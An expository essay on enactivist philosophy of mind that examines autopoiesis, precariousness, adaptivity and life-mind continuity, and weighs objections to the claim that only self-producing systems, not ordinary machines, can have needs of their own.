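# Artificial self-maintenance and precariousness: can an engineered system have needs of its own?

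## What do autopoiesis, precariousness and life-mind continuity mean?

Enactivism is the view in philosophy and cognitive science that cognition is the activity by which a living system makes its surroundings meaningful. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) developed its original form, and the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo have done most to develop it since. They hold that a system with a mind produces itself, could stop existing at any moment, and therefore has its own standards for what is good or bad for it. If they are right, most machines have no needs of their own, even if their behaviour looks purposeful.

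A thermostat and a bacterium both keep something within limits, but only the bacterium depends on its own activity to continue existing. The thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets colder than the set temperature and off when it gets warmer. Without power it stops controlling the temperature, but it remains intact and works again when the power returns. The bacterium tumbles until it finds a direction in which sugar becomes more concentrated, then swims that way, and the sugar keeps its chemistry going. If that chemistry stops, nothing repairs the membrane, the contents leak away, and the bacterium soon ceases to exist.

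The two also differ in where the limits come from. Somebody set the thermostat to 20 degrees, and it would hold 25 just as steadily, but nobody chose sugar for the bacterium. As Thompson (2004) points out in *Life and mind*, the sucrose present in the water is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, not because of anything in its molecular structure.

### Autopoiesis

Varela and his colleague Humberto Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis" (self-production) in Santiago in the early 1970s. Their essay on it was published in Chile in 1972 and appeared in English in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980). They define a machine as any system whose working depends on the relations among its parts, whatever the parts are made of. Some machines hold a variable constant, as a thermostat does with temperature. An autopoietic machine does this too, but the variable it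 holds constant is its own organization, the set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is.

The definition runs as follows. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components

1. continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network of processes that produced them, and
2. make the system a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by marking out the region in which the network operates.

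A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, nucleic acids, fats and many small molecules. Some of the proteins are enzymes, which drive the reactions that make more enzymes, so the network meets the first condition by producing what it needs to keep running. Other products meet the second condition by forming the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. Di Paolo and Thompson explain in *The Enactive Approach* that the membrane and the reactions depend on each other. The membrane keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, which would slow or stop the reactions, and only the reactions supply the material that repairs the membrane.

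Maturana and Varela contrast autopoietic systems with things that don't meet the definition. A car has many linked processes, but none of them makes the car's parts, which come from a factory. A crystal's organization consists of the positions of its parts and involves no production. An autocatalytic reaction, one whose products speed up their own formation, comes closer, but it fails because it doesn't produce the container that holds it together. Maturana and Varela also hold that a system is either autopoietic or not, and that a "half-autopoietic" system exists only in someone's description.

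Maturana and Varela also claimed that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. Their definition does not require evolution, reproduction, a particular chemistry or a natural origin. They dismissed as nonsense the fear that life would lose its wonder if people could design a living system. So the founders of the school did not exclude artificial life. A car fails their definition because it does not produce its own parts, not because people built it.

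Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis entails self-production and an instability that belongs to the system itself. They therefore reject the reading of autopoiesis as ordinary regulation of an unusual variable, which groups it with the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics who studied how systems keep their variables within bounds. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps something else from drifting, a cell has to keep itself from drifting.

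### Organizational closure and precariousness

Autopoiesis fits the single cell so closely that it fits little else, and it may not fit even animals. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, deny that a many-celled organism is itself an autopoietic unit, although its cells are, but others disagree. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, recount that when people began to apply the word to social institutions, Varela objected that they were confusing autopoiesis with autonomy. In 1979 he offered a more general concept.

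Varela called this organizational closure. A system is organizationally closed if its processes recursively depend on one another for their generation and realization, and together constitute a unit recognizable in the domain where they exist. This definition has the same two-part structure as the definition of autopoiesis, but it does not require the processes to produce components, so it is not restricted to chemistry. A nervous system does not manufacture its neurons the way a cell manufactures enzymes, but the activity of each group of neurons depends on activity elsewhere in the system and affects it in turn. Varela saw a similar pattern in the immune system, and he could now count both systems as autonomous without calling them autopoietic.

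Di Paolo and Thompson, who prefer the term "operational closure", propose testing for it by interfering with one process at a time and recording which others stop. Turning a thermostat's dial only changes the temperature the room settles at, so this does not count as a dependence. Unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation altogether, so the regulation depends on the air conditioner. A set of processes is closed if each one depends on a process in the set and another process in the set depends on it. A closed set can still depend on things outside it, as a plant depends on sunlight although the sun does not depend on plants. The scientist chooses which processes to observe, but that choice does not determine whether they form a closed set.

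Closure alone, however, is too easy to achieve to make a system autonomous. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of simple units that update according to the states of their neighbours. The steady state of each unit can depend on that of the others, which gives a closed network that hardly anyone would call autonomous. They therefore add a requirement of precariousness. A system is precarious if it would cease to exist once it stopped maintaining itself. They apply this test to each process in the network, which must run down without the support of the others, whatever help it still gets from outside. Froese and Ziemke use the term "constitutive autonomy" for a system that generates and sustains its own identity under such conditions.

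A viability constraint is the set of limits within which a system continues to exist, such as the range of temperatures a bacterium can survive. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any limits an observer chooses. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off, and they add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then violate a viability constraint in this looser sense, but it would make no difference to the robot.

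Goals are likewise extrinsic if someone outside the system imposed them, and intrinsic if they follow from the system's own organization. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that the one overriding concern of every autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that a thermostat can have this concern only metaphorically, because its designer set all its goals.

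A need is likewise intrinsic if its standard comes from the system's organization, and derived if it comes from a designer, user or observer. Enactivists use the term sense-making for a system's evaluation of what it meets as better or worse for its own continuation, and they identify this with basic cognition. Di Paolo adds that sense-making requires adaptivity, a capacity to detect and counteract a drift towards the limits of viability. These definitions specify what it would be to have intrinsic goals, but none of them proves that a precarious, self-producing system has any.

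### Life-mind continuity

Enactivists use the term "continuity thesis" for several claims about how life and mind are connected. The weak form is that life and mind share basic principles of organization, so that a mind's organization is a richer version of what any cell already has. The strong form is that every living thing has at least a minimal mind. A further claim is that only living things can have minds.

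Authors label the continuity claims differently. In a 2004 paper, Thompson calls the claim that life and mind share principles "strong" continuity. In his later book *Mind in Life*, he writes of "deep" continuity. Michael Wheeler notes that this, at least as first stated, is what he and others had called strong continuity. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind* (2021), Wiese and Friston use "weak" for the claim that every living system has a basic mind.

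Only the claim that life is necessary for mind bears directly on machines. If it is true, no lifeless machine can have a mind, and an engineer could build a mind only by making something alive. Even if every bacterium has a minimal mind, it doesn't follow that a robot without a metabolism lacks one, just as the fact that all birds have wings doesn't show that bats have none. If life and mind share principles, even less follows, since a machine might share them too.

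Froese and Ziemke defend a more permissive requirement of this sort. They hold that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, but they decline to claim that the two together suffice for intentional agency. Because constitutive autonomy is a broader category than metabolism, a machine could apparently meet both conditions without being an artificial cell, provided that its own activity really kept it in existence.

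Thompson's argument for the strong form is the best known, and it has five steps. Life is autopoiesis. Autopoiesis brings about a self, meaning an individual body that maintains itself. A self brings with it a world, meaning the part of the surroundings that the self can interact with. Having a self and a world means making sense of the surroundings, as a bacterium does when sugar attracts it. Sense-making is cognition, minimally defined as sensing and moving in ways that keep the organism viable.

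Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, objected that equating life with cognition confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replies that adaptation is a background condition that every organism meets as long as it does not disintegrate, whereas cognition is the activity that maintains that condition. This reply separates the two concepts but does not show that the activity should be called "cognition". Someone who reserves the word for memory or reasoning can accept most of the argument and still reject that label.

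Even with that step, Thompson did not conclude that a cell's sense-making had to be conscious. He argued that being conscious of something seems to involve being able to form intentions about it, and that there is no reason to credit a single cell with that kind of access to its own sense-making. The biologist Lynn Margulis disagreed and wrote of "microbial consciousness". In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), Thompson found a plausible case that all life feels, but also a gap between responding differently to what is good or bad and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He found the case that only animals are sentient inconclusive too. An artificial system that passed the enactivist test would thus have something at stake, but that would not settle whether it felt anything.

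### How purposes came back in

The idea that such systems have purposes of their own was a late addition. Maturana had written in 1970 that living is itself a process of cognition, yet he and Varela insisted two years later that living systems are "purposeless systems". They argued that purposes belong to an observer's description. The observer compares an early state with a later one, places the machine in some wider context, and says that the early state occurred for the sake of the later one, but no goal plays a part in the process itself. They said this of both built machines and organisms, so for them a bacterium differed from a thermostat in producing itself, not in having a goal.

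The word "enaction" entered the field with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They drew heavily on Buddhist thought and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and said little about autopoiesis. They also praised Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted to their surroundings through layers of simple behaviours instead of using an internal model, and called this work a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese and Ziemke remark that many researchers would no longer call it that, because the robots lack constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. By 2009, a machine could no longer qualify as enactive just by the way it sensed and moved, because its own existence had to depend on what it did.

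Varela had long denied that organisms have purposes, but he changed his mind in 1999. When Thompson asked him by email that June whether he still rejected purposes, Varela was "still quite suspicious" and preferred to talk about sense-making. This did not satisfy Thompson, because sense-making already seems to involve purpose. By December Varela granted that there is a full-fledged teleology (directedness towards ends), though one intrinsic to "life in action". Weber and Varela then defended this position in print, without mentioning his earlier view. Drawing on Immanuel Kant and the philosopher Hans Jonas, they argued that an organism, by producing itself, already pursues the purpose of maintaining its identity, and that its surroundings gain meaning from that purpose.

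Thompson has suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. The definition of autopoiesis can stay free of purposes, as the founders wanted, while purposiveness arises when an actual autopoietic system deals with its environment. This seems coherent, but it means that satisfying both clauses of the definition is not enough to show that a system has intrinsic needs. That would take a further argument that something matters to the system.

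Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), which he and Varela first planned as a sequel to *The Embodied Mind*, brought the biology and the phenomenology together. Some writers call the resulting position "autopoietic enactivism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the label is contested because its supposed adherents regard autopoiesis as at most necessary, not sufficient, for important forms of cognition. The position also differs from Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory, which is often called "enactive" too. The sensorimotor theory explains perception by a perceiver's practical grasp of how sensations change with movement, but it does not explain what makes the perceiver an agent.

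## Why would needs of one's own require a body that produces itself?

Enactivists hold that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless the system keeps itself in existence. No single author gives the whole argument for this view. Kant supplied its idea of an organism, Hans Jonas its idea of concern, and Varela and Di Paolo most of its biology. The combined argument, kept close to their own terms, runs as follows.

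1. An organism is what Kant called a natural purpose. Its parts produce one another, so it is both cause and effect of itself.
2. An organism therefore exists only through its own activity, and it stops existing if the activity stops.
3. Whatever has to keep acting in order to exist has what Jonas called a concern, which is at least to carry on being.
4. This concern amounts to a point of view, from which things in the surroundings are good or bad. Jonas took this step too, and Weber and Varela tied it to autopoiesis.
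5. If things are to be better or worse for the organism, and not just harmless or fatal, it must also register where it is heading and correct its course. Di Paolo calls this capacity adaptivity.
6. A machine that goes on existing whether or not it does anything has no such concern, so its goals belong to the people who built it or use it.

Biologists can check whether a cell's parts produce one another and whether the cell dies when this production stops. Most of the difficulty is in establishing whether the cell is concerned about dying, which they can't check in the same way.

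### Kant's natural purpose

The usual example of a purpose is a thing that somebody made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant defined a purpose as the object of a concept, where the concept is the cause of the object. A table, for example, exists because a carpenter had it in mind. Organisms look just as purposive, but we find no maker. Kant also did not accept explanations of natural things by their usefulness to something else, such as the idea that God made rivers so that people could sail on them.

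In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant proposed that an organism is a purpose in a different way, because it is both cause and effect of itself. Froese and Ziemke list three ways he thought this was true of a tree. It produces other trees, which keeps its species going. It produces itself as an individual through its metabolism. And its parts, such as roots and leaves, depend on one another for their preservation.

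Kant set two conditions for a natural purpose. Every part must exist for the sake of the others and of the whole, and the parts must form a whole because each is cause and effect of the others. A watch meets only the first condition, since its wheels exist for the sake of the watch but don't make one another. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, another influence on the enactivists, described the contrast as one of direction. A watchmaker makes the parts and then brings them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and grows its organs outwards.

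Kant held that the limits of human minds require us to judge organisms as having purposes, but he did not claim to know that they really have them. The title of his section 65 refers cautiously to "things regarded as natural purposes". Weber and Varela want to remove this restriction, arguing that purposiveness is a feature of the organism itself because autopoiesis is an empirical theory of how parts and whole produce one another.

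Biology alone would not be enough to support Weber and Varela's conclusion. Kant already accepted that an organism's parts produce one another, but he doubted whether we could know that this circular process is purposive. A better account of its chemistry does not remove that doubt. Weber and Varela seem to recognize this, because they say that we can get beyond Kant only by combining the biology with Jonas's philosophy.

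### Jonas's torpedo

Jonas developed his view partly in opposition to cybernetics. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposive behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system keeps acting to reduce the difference between its present state and a target state. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, senses where a ship is and adjusts its course when the ship turns.

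Jonas asked whether a torpedo guided by feedback is a whole with an identity of its own, so that the purpose could belong to it. As Froese and Ziemke report, he answered that sensing and moving are not enough, because a centre of concern must lie between them. He thought the torpedo lacked an organism's need to stay active. A feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". One could add that a torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its target, so success in its task can hardly be good for it.

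This contrast rests on an observation about metabolism. A living cell constantly replaces its matter, and it remains the same individual only by doing so. If the exchange stopped for good, the cell would be dead. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The organism is free of any particular matter, but it must keep replacing the matter it has. Froese and Ziemke point out that a robot's identity lies entirely in its present material arrangement, so it is still the same robot when its battery runs down. Engineers have good reason to want this, because the machine stays intact when the power fails.

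The torpedo example shows that a system can behave in a goal-directed way without having anything at stake. It is less clear that the example shows what Jonas wanted to show about organisms. A cell must keep going to exist, but it does not follow that the cell is concerned to exist. Jonas himself wrote that "we impute concern" to an entity that carries on by constant regeneration, which suggests that the concern may be something we attribute to it. Critics of the school deny that self-maintenance creates any norm.

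Froese and Ziemke infer that current AI systems have nothing to be concerned about, because they continue to exist whatever they do. This inference also needs a further premise. Even if everything that must keep itself going has concerns, other things might have them too. To exclude those, an enactivist has to argue by elimination that if a system's existence does not depend on what it does, then its existence sets no standard for its behaviour, and the standard must come from a designer, a user or an observer. This is plausible for a torpedo, but it assumes that there are no other possible sources of a standard.

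### From self-production to a point of view

According to Froese and Ziemke, Jonas reasoned from concern to a perspective in which events are good or bad for a being that must keep producing itself, depending on whether they help it continue. Weber and Varela connect this idea with autopoiesis, describing self-production as a kind of self-affirmation. They argue that an organism with the purpose of maintaining its identity also has the purpose of creating sense, which turns its environment into a world. They use "environment" for the physical impacts that reach the organism and "world" for those impacts as the organism evaluates them in maintaining itself.

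A cell's world, in this sense, includes only what affects its self-production, which leaves out most of what happens around it. Everything in that world acquires one of two values for the cell, attraction or repulsion. Weber and Varela conclude that every contact an organism has with its world has value for it, and they call this subjectivity, even in the simplest organisms.

They mean that the organism has to maintain a particular form, from moment to moment, in matter that would not keep that form by itself, and not merely that it aims to last. A stone lasts much longer than an organism, and they quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were the point, life should never have started. The need to maintain a form is also why they object to treating the body as a machine that carries out a genetic program. The genes influence the form, but only as the living body uses them for its current needs.

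Weber and Varela admit that one can describe the circle of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but they maintain that a point of view comes into being along with the circle. Their evidence is our own case. They write that we are living beings before we are scientists, and that we know from within what it is to want to go on existing. In their view, when we watch a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we can understand what it is doing because we strive in the same way.

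Von Uexküll had reasoned similarly, and Froese and Ziemke set out his argument in three steps. If I accept from my own experience that I act in a meaningful world, I can reject the claim that I am only a mechanical structure. If I also experience other animals as agents, I can reject the same claim about them. It is then reasonable to suppose that the behaviour a scientist records from outside makes up a lived world for the animal, which von Uexküll called its *Umwelt*.

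Jonas's slogan for this way of thinking was that life can be known only by life. Thompson interprets it as a claim about what makes biological knowledge possible. He argues that the concept of an organism gets its meaning from our experience of our own living bodies, so a purely intellectual mind with no body could not pick out organisms even if it knew the position of every particle.

If Thompson is right, his claim would explain how people come to see bacteria as purposive, but it would not show that they are right to do so. The claim assumes that we know living things as organisms in his sense, which a sceptic about bacterial purposes can deny. The sceptic may say that we know a great deal about the chemistry of bacteria, but attribute purposes to them only out of habit. The appeal to experience is strongest for animals that resemble us, and weaker for a single cell, which resembles us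 very little.

### Why staying alive is not enough

Di Paolo, writing from inside the school, objected to the step from self-production to a point of view. His 2005 paper *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* argued that self-production by itself gives a system too little to evaluate anything with. Autopoiesis has no degrees, so the only norm that follows from it is all-or-nothing. Froese and Ziemke point out that any event that doesn't destroy the system is then good for it, including a fall off a cliff up to the moment of impact. An event that does destroy the system isn't bad for it either, because no system remains for the event to be bad for.

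The bacterium in a sugar gradient shows what is missing. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), describes how it finds its way. Many rod-shaped bacteria swim by rotating flagella, thin filaments anchored in the membrane. When the flagella turn in a coordinated way they form a propeller and the cell swims straight, and when the coordination breaks down the cell tumbles about at random. Such cells can detect around fifty chemicals, and they register how the concentration changes over time as they move. The rest is simple:

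1. While the sugar concentration rises, or at least doesn't fall, the cell keeps swimming in the same direction.
2. When the concentration falls, the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing in some new direction.
3. If the concentration rises in the new direction, the cell swims on, and otherwise it tumbles again.

By repeating this, bacteria can travel long distances to better places without knowing in advance which way is up the gradient. A cell in thin sugar that is getting thinner moves, even though it is still producing itself. By the all-or-nothing norm, it is doing as well as a cell in rich sugar and has no reason to move. As Thompson puts it, more sugar is better than less for the bacterium, but autopoiesis alone does not allow for degrees of better or worse.

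Chemists have also made systems that produce themselves but do not adjust to changes around them as bacteria do. Thompson mentions vesicles, small closed bubbles of membrane, which produce more of their own membrane through self-accelerating reactions and can repair a rupture in it. They have no metabolism inside. Thompson concluded from these vesicles and similar mathematical models that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for living.

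### Adaptivity

Di Paolo started from the fact that even a minimal autopoietic system can survive some disturbances. The states it can be in without falling apart form a bounded set, which may change over time, and he called this its viability set. A system that merely tolerates disturbance is robust. Adaptivity is more than that. It is a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment so that, when its states come close enough to the boundary of viability,

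1. the system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly; and
2. as a result, tendencies towards the boundary turn into tendencies away from it, or at least come closer to doing so, and future states do not reach the boundary while still heading outwards.

An imaginary cell with a single variable makes this easier to follow. Let *n* be its store of nutrient, and suppose that the cell dies if *n* falls below 10 units. It burns 2 units a minute, and where it is now it takes in only 1, so the store changes at a rate of

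d*n*/d*t* = 1 − 2 = −1 unit per minute.

If the cell starts with 60 units and does nothing, it will reach the limit after 50 minutes. Until then it is robust, because it keeps producing itself whether it has 50 units, 20 or 11. But nothing in the cell treats 11 units as worse than 50.

Suppose the cell now tumbles and swims off in a new direction whenever its store is below 30 units and falling. It starts to do this after half an hour and finds richer water 5 minutes later, when the store is down to 25 units. There it takes in 3 units a minute, so the rate becomes 3 − 2 = +1, ignoring any units used in swimming, and the store begins to recover. The cell tumbles at 25 units when the store is falling but not at 26 when it is rising, so its response depends on the trend as well as the level, as Di Paolo's first condition requires. The change in rate from −1 to +1 satisfies his second condition.

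The cell could also respond by burning less. If it cut its consumption to 1.2 units a minute without moving, the store would fall by only 0.2 a minute, and the 15 units above the limit would last 75 minutes instead of 15. This brings the bad tendency closer to a good one, but the cell still dies if nothing else changes. To meet the definition in full, the store must stop falling by the time it reaches 10, so that d*n*/d*t* is zero or more at the limit.

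The phrase "in some circumstances" means that a cell can be adaptive even if it is in water with no sugar anywhere and will die however well it swims. The cell also doesn't need an external measure of how close it is to death. Froese and Ziemke explain that it only has to monitor its own internal effort, since a more serious threat takes more regulation to counteract.

Thompson treats the swimming bacterium as a case of adaptivity, and it is mostly a good one. Di Paolo's definition concerns how close the cell is to its own limits, but the cell's receptors respond to sugar outside it. The example therefore fits only to the extent that the cell's own condition worsens when the outside sugar falls.

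### Why regulation alone is not enough either

The equations for the imaginary cell would work equally well for a robot vacuum cleaner if *n* stood for battery charge and the machine drove to its dock when the charge got low. If sense-making required only adaptivity, the vacuum cleaner would seem to be capable of sense-making.

Di Paolo's reply depends on where the limit comes from. On his account, autopoiesis generates the purpose, and adaptivity enables the organism to evaluate its needs and find more ways of serving that purpose. A cell ceases to exist at its limit, whereas a vacuum cleaner only stops cleaning until somebody charges it. The vacuum cleaner has a boundary of operation, which its makers had reasons to care about, but not a boundary of viability as defined.

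Bourgine and Stewart were sympathetic to autopoiesis but held that self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. They proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint, a notion they deliberately left vague. Their example, an imaginary robot on a table, would then be cognitive without being autopoietic. They also modeled a simple chemical system mathematically and considered it autopoietic but not cognitive.

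Froese and Ziemke object that an observer can set such a constraint at will, and they also raise a problem about agency. Bourgine and Stewart count as an action any interaction that affects the environment or changes the system's relation to it. But if somebody bumps into the table and the robot slides, its relation to the table also changes, and we can't tell from the definition whether the robot acted. Di Paolo therefore distinguishes being coupled to an environment, as everything is, from regulating that coupling, as an organism does. Froese and Ziemke hold that such regulation must proceed from a centre, and that only a system that constitutes its own identity provides one.

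The philosopher Donn Welton raised a related objection to Thompson, that the sugar also controls the bacterium, since it draws the cell up the gradient. Thompson agreed that the influence runs both ways, but replied that the organism can still modulate the relationship in a way that the environment typically cannot. He compared the organism to a gliding bird, which is carried by the wind but sets its own wings.

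This is a reasonable account of what distinguishes an agent from its surroundings, but it doesn't establish that an agent must produce itself. A vacuum cleaner also modulates its relation to the floor without the floor doing the same. Any argument that the vacuum cleaner is not an agent therefore has to rest on where its limits come from. Bitbol and Luisi, who worked on chemical autopoiesis, took an intermediate position. They accepted much of Bourgine and Stewart's definition but held that minimal cognition requires both a self-constituted identity and interaction with the environment, and that autopoiesis does not guarantee the interaction.

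### The five steps

Froese and Ziemke combine both requirements by adapting Thompson's five steps from life to mind. Thompson starts by equating life with autopoiesis, but they start with constitutive autonomy and adaptivity and revise the later steps accordingly. The right-hand column below shows what kind of support each step has.

| Step | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| 1. Life is constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity. | A definition. Biologists can test how well it fits by looking for organisms that lack either property. |
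| 2. Constitutive autonomy entails the emergence of an identity. | Mostly a matter of definition, since such a system is a unit that sustains itself. Whether a particular system is one is an empirical question. |
| 3. The emergence of an adaptive identity entails the emergence of a world. | Empirical as regards what the system can detect and act on. That this is a world *for* the system rests on our experience of being alive. |
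| 4. The emergence of an adaptive identity and its world is sense-making. | A definition of the term. That anything has significance from the system's own perspective again rests on our experience. |
| 5. Sense-making is cognition. | A definition. |

Froese and Ziemke note that Varela's notion of closure applies even to social systems. Taken literally, the definition of life would therefore count a precarious and adaptive institution as a living thing, which few biologists would accept. But the argument about needs can do without the word "life" as long as the two properties are enough to account for needs.

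The claim about needs also doesn't depend on equating sense-making with cognition. By 2011 Thompson preferred to say that cognition is one kind of sense-making. He thought that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but is not cognitive, if being cognitive means being directed towards objects as having more to them than they show at the moment. A cell could need sugar without being cognitive in this richer sense.

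The remaining step is from a set of interactions to a world that matters to somebody. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that it doesn't follow by logical necessity that our meaningful perspective is grounded in our precarious, metabolic way of existing. They also say their account doesn't solve the "hard problem" of why there is something it is like to be a living thing. They think this way of existing has the right kind of characteristics to ground such a perspective, and they ask readers to judge the claim by the theoretical coherence it provides. That is a fair request, but it makes the argument weaker than a proof. Someone who can make equally good sense of organisms without attributing concern to cells need not accept it.

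It also leaves the status of machines less settled than the contrast with the torpedo suggests. Di Paolo left open whether a robot without a metabolism could qualify. Froese and Ziemke, whose design principles for artificial agents depend on that possibility, set aside whether metabolism is the only way to exist by acting. If there is another way, the body need not be chemical, but its continued existence would still have to depend on what it does.

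## Does self-maintenance by itself create norms or cognition?

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. If this process stops, the flame no longer exists. Yet few people would say, except figuratively, that oxygen is good for the flame or that a draught is bad for it. Enactivists say such things about a bacterium and mean them literally, so they have to explain what the bacterium has that the flame lacks.

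### Closed loops and purposes

The flame is an example from Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, who compare two ways of studying organisms, which they call the naturalistic and existentialist attitudes. Maturana took the naturalistic attitude, holding that living things, like rivers and lightning, do what they do without any goals. Enactivists take the existentialist attitude. They start from our own experience of choosing and acting for reasons, and they see no ground for assuming that other organisms lack what we find in ourselves. Villalobos and Ward don't try to refute this attitude, but they argue that nobody can derive it from the way living systems are organized, as Thompson tries to do in *Mind in Life*.

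Thompson describes an autonomous system as one that determines itself, and contrasts a living cell with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Ward answer with Maturana's idea of structural determinism, which holds that when something outside a physical system affects it, the system's own make-up determines what happens next. Pressing a button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the recorder plays music instead of washing clothes because of how it is built. In this sense a tape recorder determines itself as much as a cell does, so if cells are special, the reason must be their closure.

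Thompson's closure argument uses the loop between sensing and moving. A bacterium's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. The loop runs through the water as well as the cell. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer can treat sensing as the start and movement as the end, or the reverse, and nothing in the loop makes either description more accurate. Nor does anything in it mark one part as the organism and another as the world that the organism is directed towards. Maturana concluded that for a living system operating as a closed system "there is no inside or outside".

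Thompson also argues that sucrose is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's body determines which features of its surroundings can affect it. But a flame is selective too. Oxygen and nitrogen dioxide keep it burning, while argon and carbon dioxide play no part. Hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither closure nor selectivity alone amounts to having a purpose. They allow that the two together might, but then enactivists need to explain why the combination would.

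The best reply is that they examined the wrong loop. The loop of sensing and moving may well be symmetrical, but the loop of production is not. A cell makes its membrane and enzymes but not the water it swims in, which would still be there if the cell died. Froese and Ziemke had already pointed to this asymmetry, arguing that an organism has a domain of interactions only because it keeps producing itself, whereas a typical robot has one whatever it does. We can therefore tell the organism from its surroundings by what produces what, without relying on an observer's point of view.

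This also separates the cell from the flame, at least partly. A flame draws in fresh air as hot gas rises from it, but it doesn't make the wick that holds it in place or a boundary that encloses it. It also lacks adaptivity, because it can't detect that oxygen is running low and respond. Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity out of their discussion and accept that enactivists might justify the existentialist attitude on other grounds.

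Their objection still holds in a narrower form. The asymmetry shows that a cell's processes depend on one another, while its surroundings don't depend on them in the same way. Maturana could accept this, along with the regulation that Di Paolo describes, and still regard it all as a series of events with certain effects. Enactivists need something more to show that the cell would be *worse off* if these processes stopped. For this, Weber and Varela appealed to our experience of being alive, and the argument about circles and flames doesn't rule that out.

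### Avoiding an end and valuing a life

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, the philosopher Nathaniel Barrett asks whether Jonas's idea of concern can supply what is missing. He thinks enactivism improved when it began to treat the mind as a process that generates values, because most rival theories describe cognition as problem-solving and assume that the values are already built in. But he objects that enactivists define norms too narrowly for what they want norms to explain.

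A proscriptive norm rules out some states and treats the rest alike. Under a speed limit of 50, for example, driving at 30 and driving at 45 comply equally. A prescriptive norm gives the system something to aim for. Barrett finds that enactivist norms are purely proscriptive wherever enactivists define them precisely, because they rule out only leaving the limits of viability. Varela, Thompson and Rosch chose this kind of norm deliberately in *The Embodied Mind*. They held that evolution only weeds out organisms that can't survive, and rejected the idea that it pushes organisms towards the best possible design.

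Weber and Varela seem to go further, because they describe self-maintenance as self-affirmation. An organism that affirms itself presumably values its own existence. Barrett doubts that precariousness gives us grounds to say this. A flame also goes out unless it sustains itself, and we don't conclude that it values burning.

Di Paolo's adaptivity goes some way beyond bare survival, but Barrett argues that it doesn't go far enough. The imaginary cell from the previous section responds only when its store of nutrient falls below 30 units, so nothing in the cell makes 60 units better than 31. Barrett points out that, by Di Paolo's own definition, whatever a system does in this neutral region doesn't seem to count as behaviour. He also argues that an adaptive system aims only to restore itself, not to become a new version of itself, and that it ends up better organized than before only by luck.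 He doubts that norms of this kind could account for creativity or enjoyment.

Real bacteria raise the same problem, because they swim towards more sugar even when they are not close to starving. An enactivist could call this a precaution, since a cell with more in store can survive a longer shortage. More sugar would then be better only as protection against death. If it is better in some further way, the definition needs to include a positive norm. But Barrett thinks positive norms conflict with autonomy, presumably because a standard beyond the system's own continuation would have to come from somewhere else.

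Enactivists have a good answer to the narrower question of needs. To need something is to be unable to do without it. A person who takes no pleasure in drinking water still needs it. A system whose only norm was to stay within its limits could therefore have needs, even if it had no pleasures or ambitions. Di Paolo and his colleagues also allow that a single organism may contain several autonomous "selves", so a state harmless to one can threaten another. Barrett agrees that this makes the account considerably richer, although each self's norms are still proscriptive.

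This leaves open whether the limit is a norm *for the cell* or only a fact about it. Enactivists might reply that, for something as simple as a cell, to value continuing just is to regulate itself so that it continues. That would settle the question only by definition, and "value" would then mean much less than Jonas's "concern" suggests.

### Cognition without self-production

Barrett asks how much value self-production can explain. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (2004), an article that shares its title with Maturana and Varela's book, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart ask whether cognition requires self-production. Their definition of cognition requires only that sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint.

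Bourgine and Stewart imagine a robot that moves about on a table and must neither fall off the edge nor stay still. If it could stay still, it would be safe without sensing anything. Because it has to keep moving, it must detect the edge and turn away in time. As long as it does so, it is cognitive by their definition, although it produces none of its own parts. They conclude that autopoiesis is not necessary for cognition.

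To show that autopoiesis is not sufficient either, they built a mathematical model of a minimal self-producing system in three dimensions. It consists of a closed membrane and the reactions that maintain it:

1. Pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes.
2. Raw material enters from outside, and reactions within the membrane turn it into new pieces.
3. A new piece that reaches a hole fills it.

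The system lasts as long as repair keeps pace with decay. If too many holes open in the membrane, the new pieces leak out before they can fill them, and the system falls apart. The reactions make the membrane and the membrane holds the reactions together, so the system meets both conditions for autopoiesis. But Bourgine and Stewart don't think it can usefully be said to sense or act. The pieces that fill holes simply drift into them, without anything detecting the damage.

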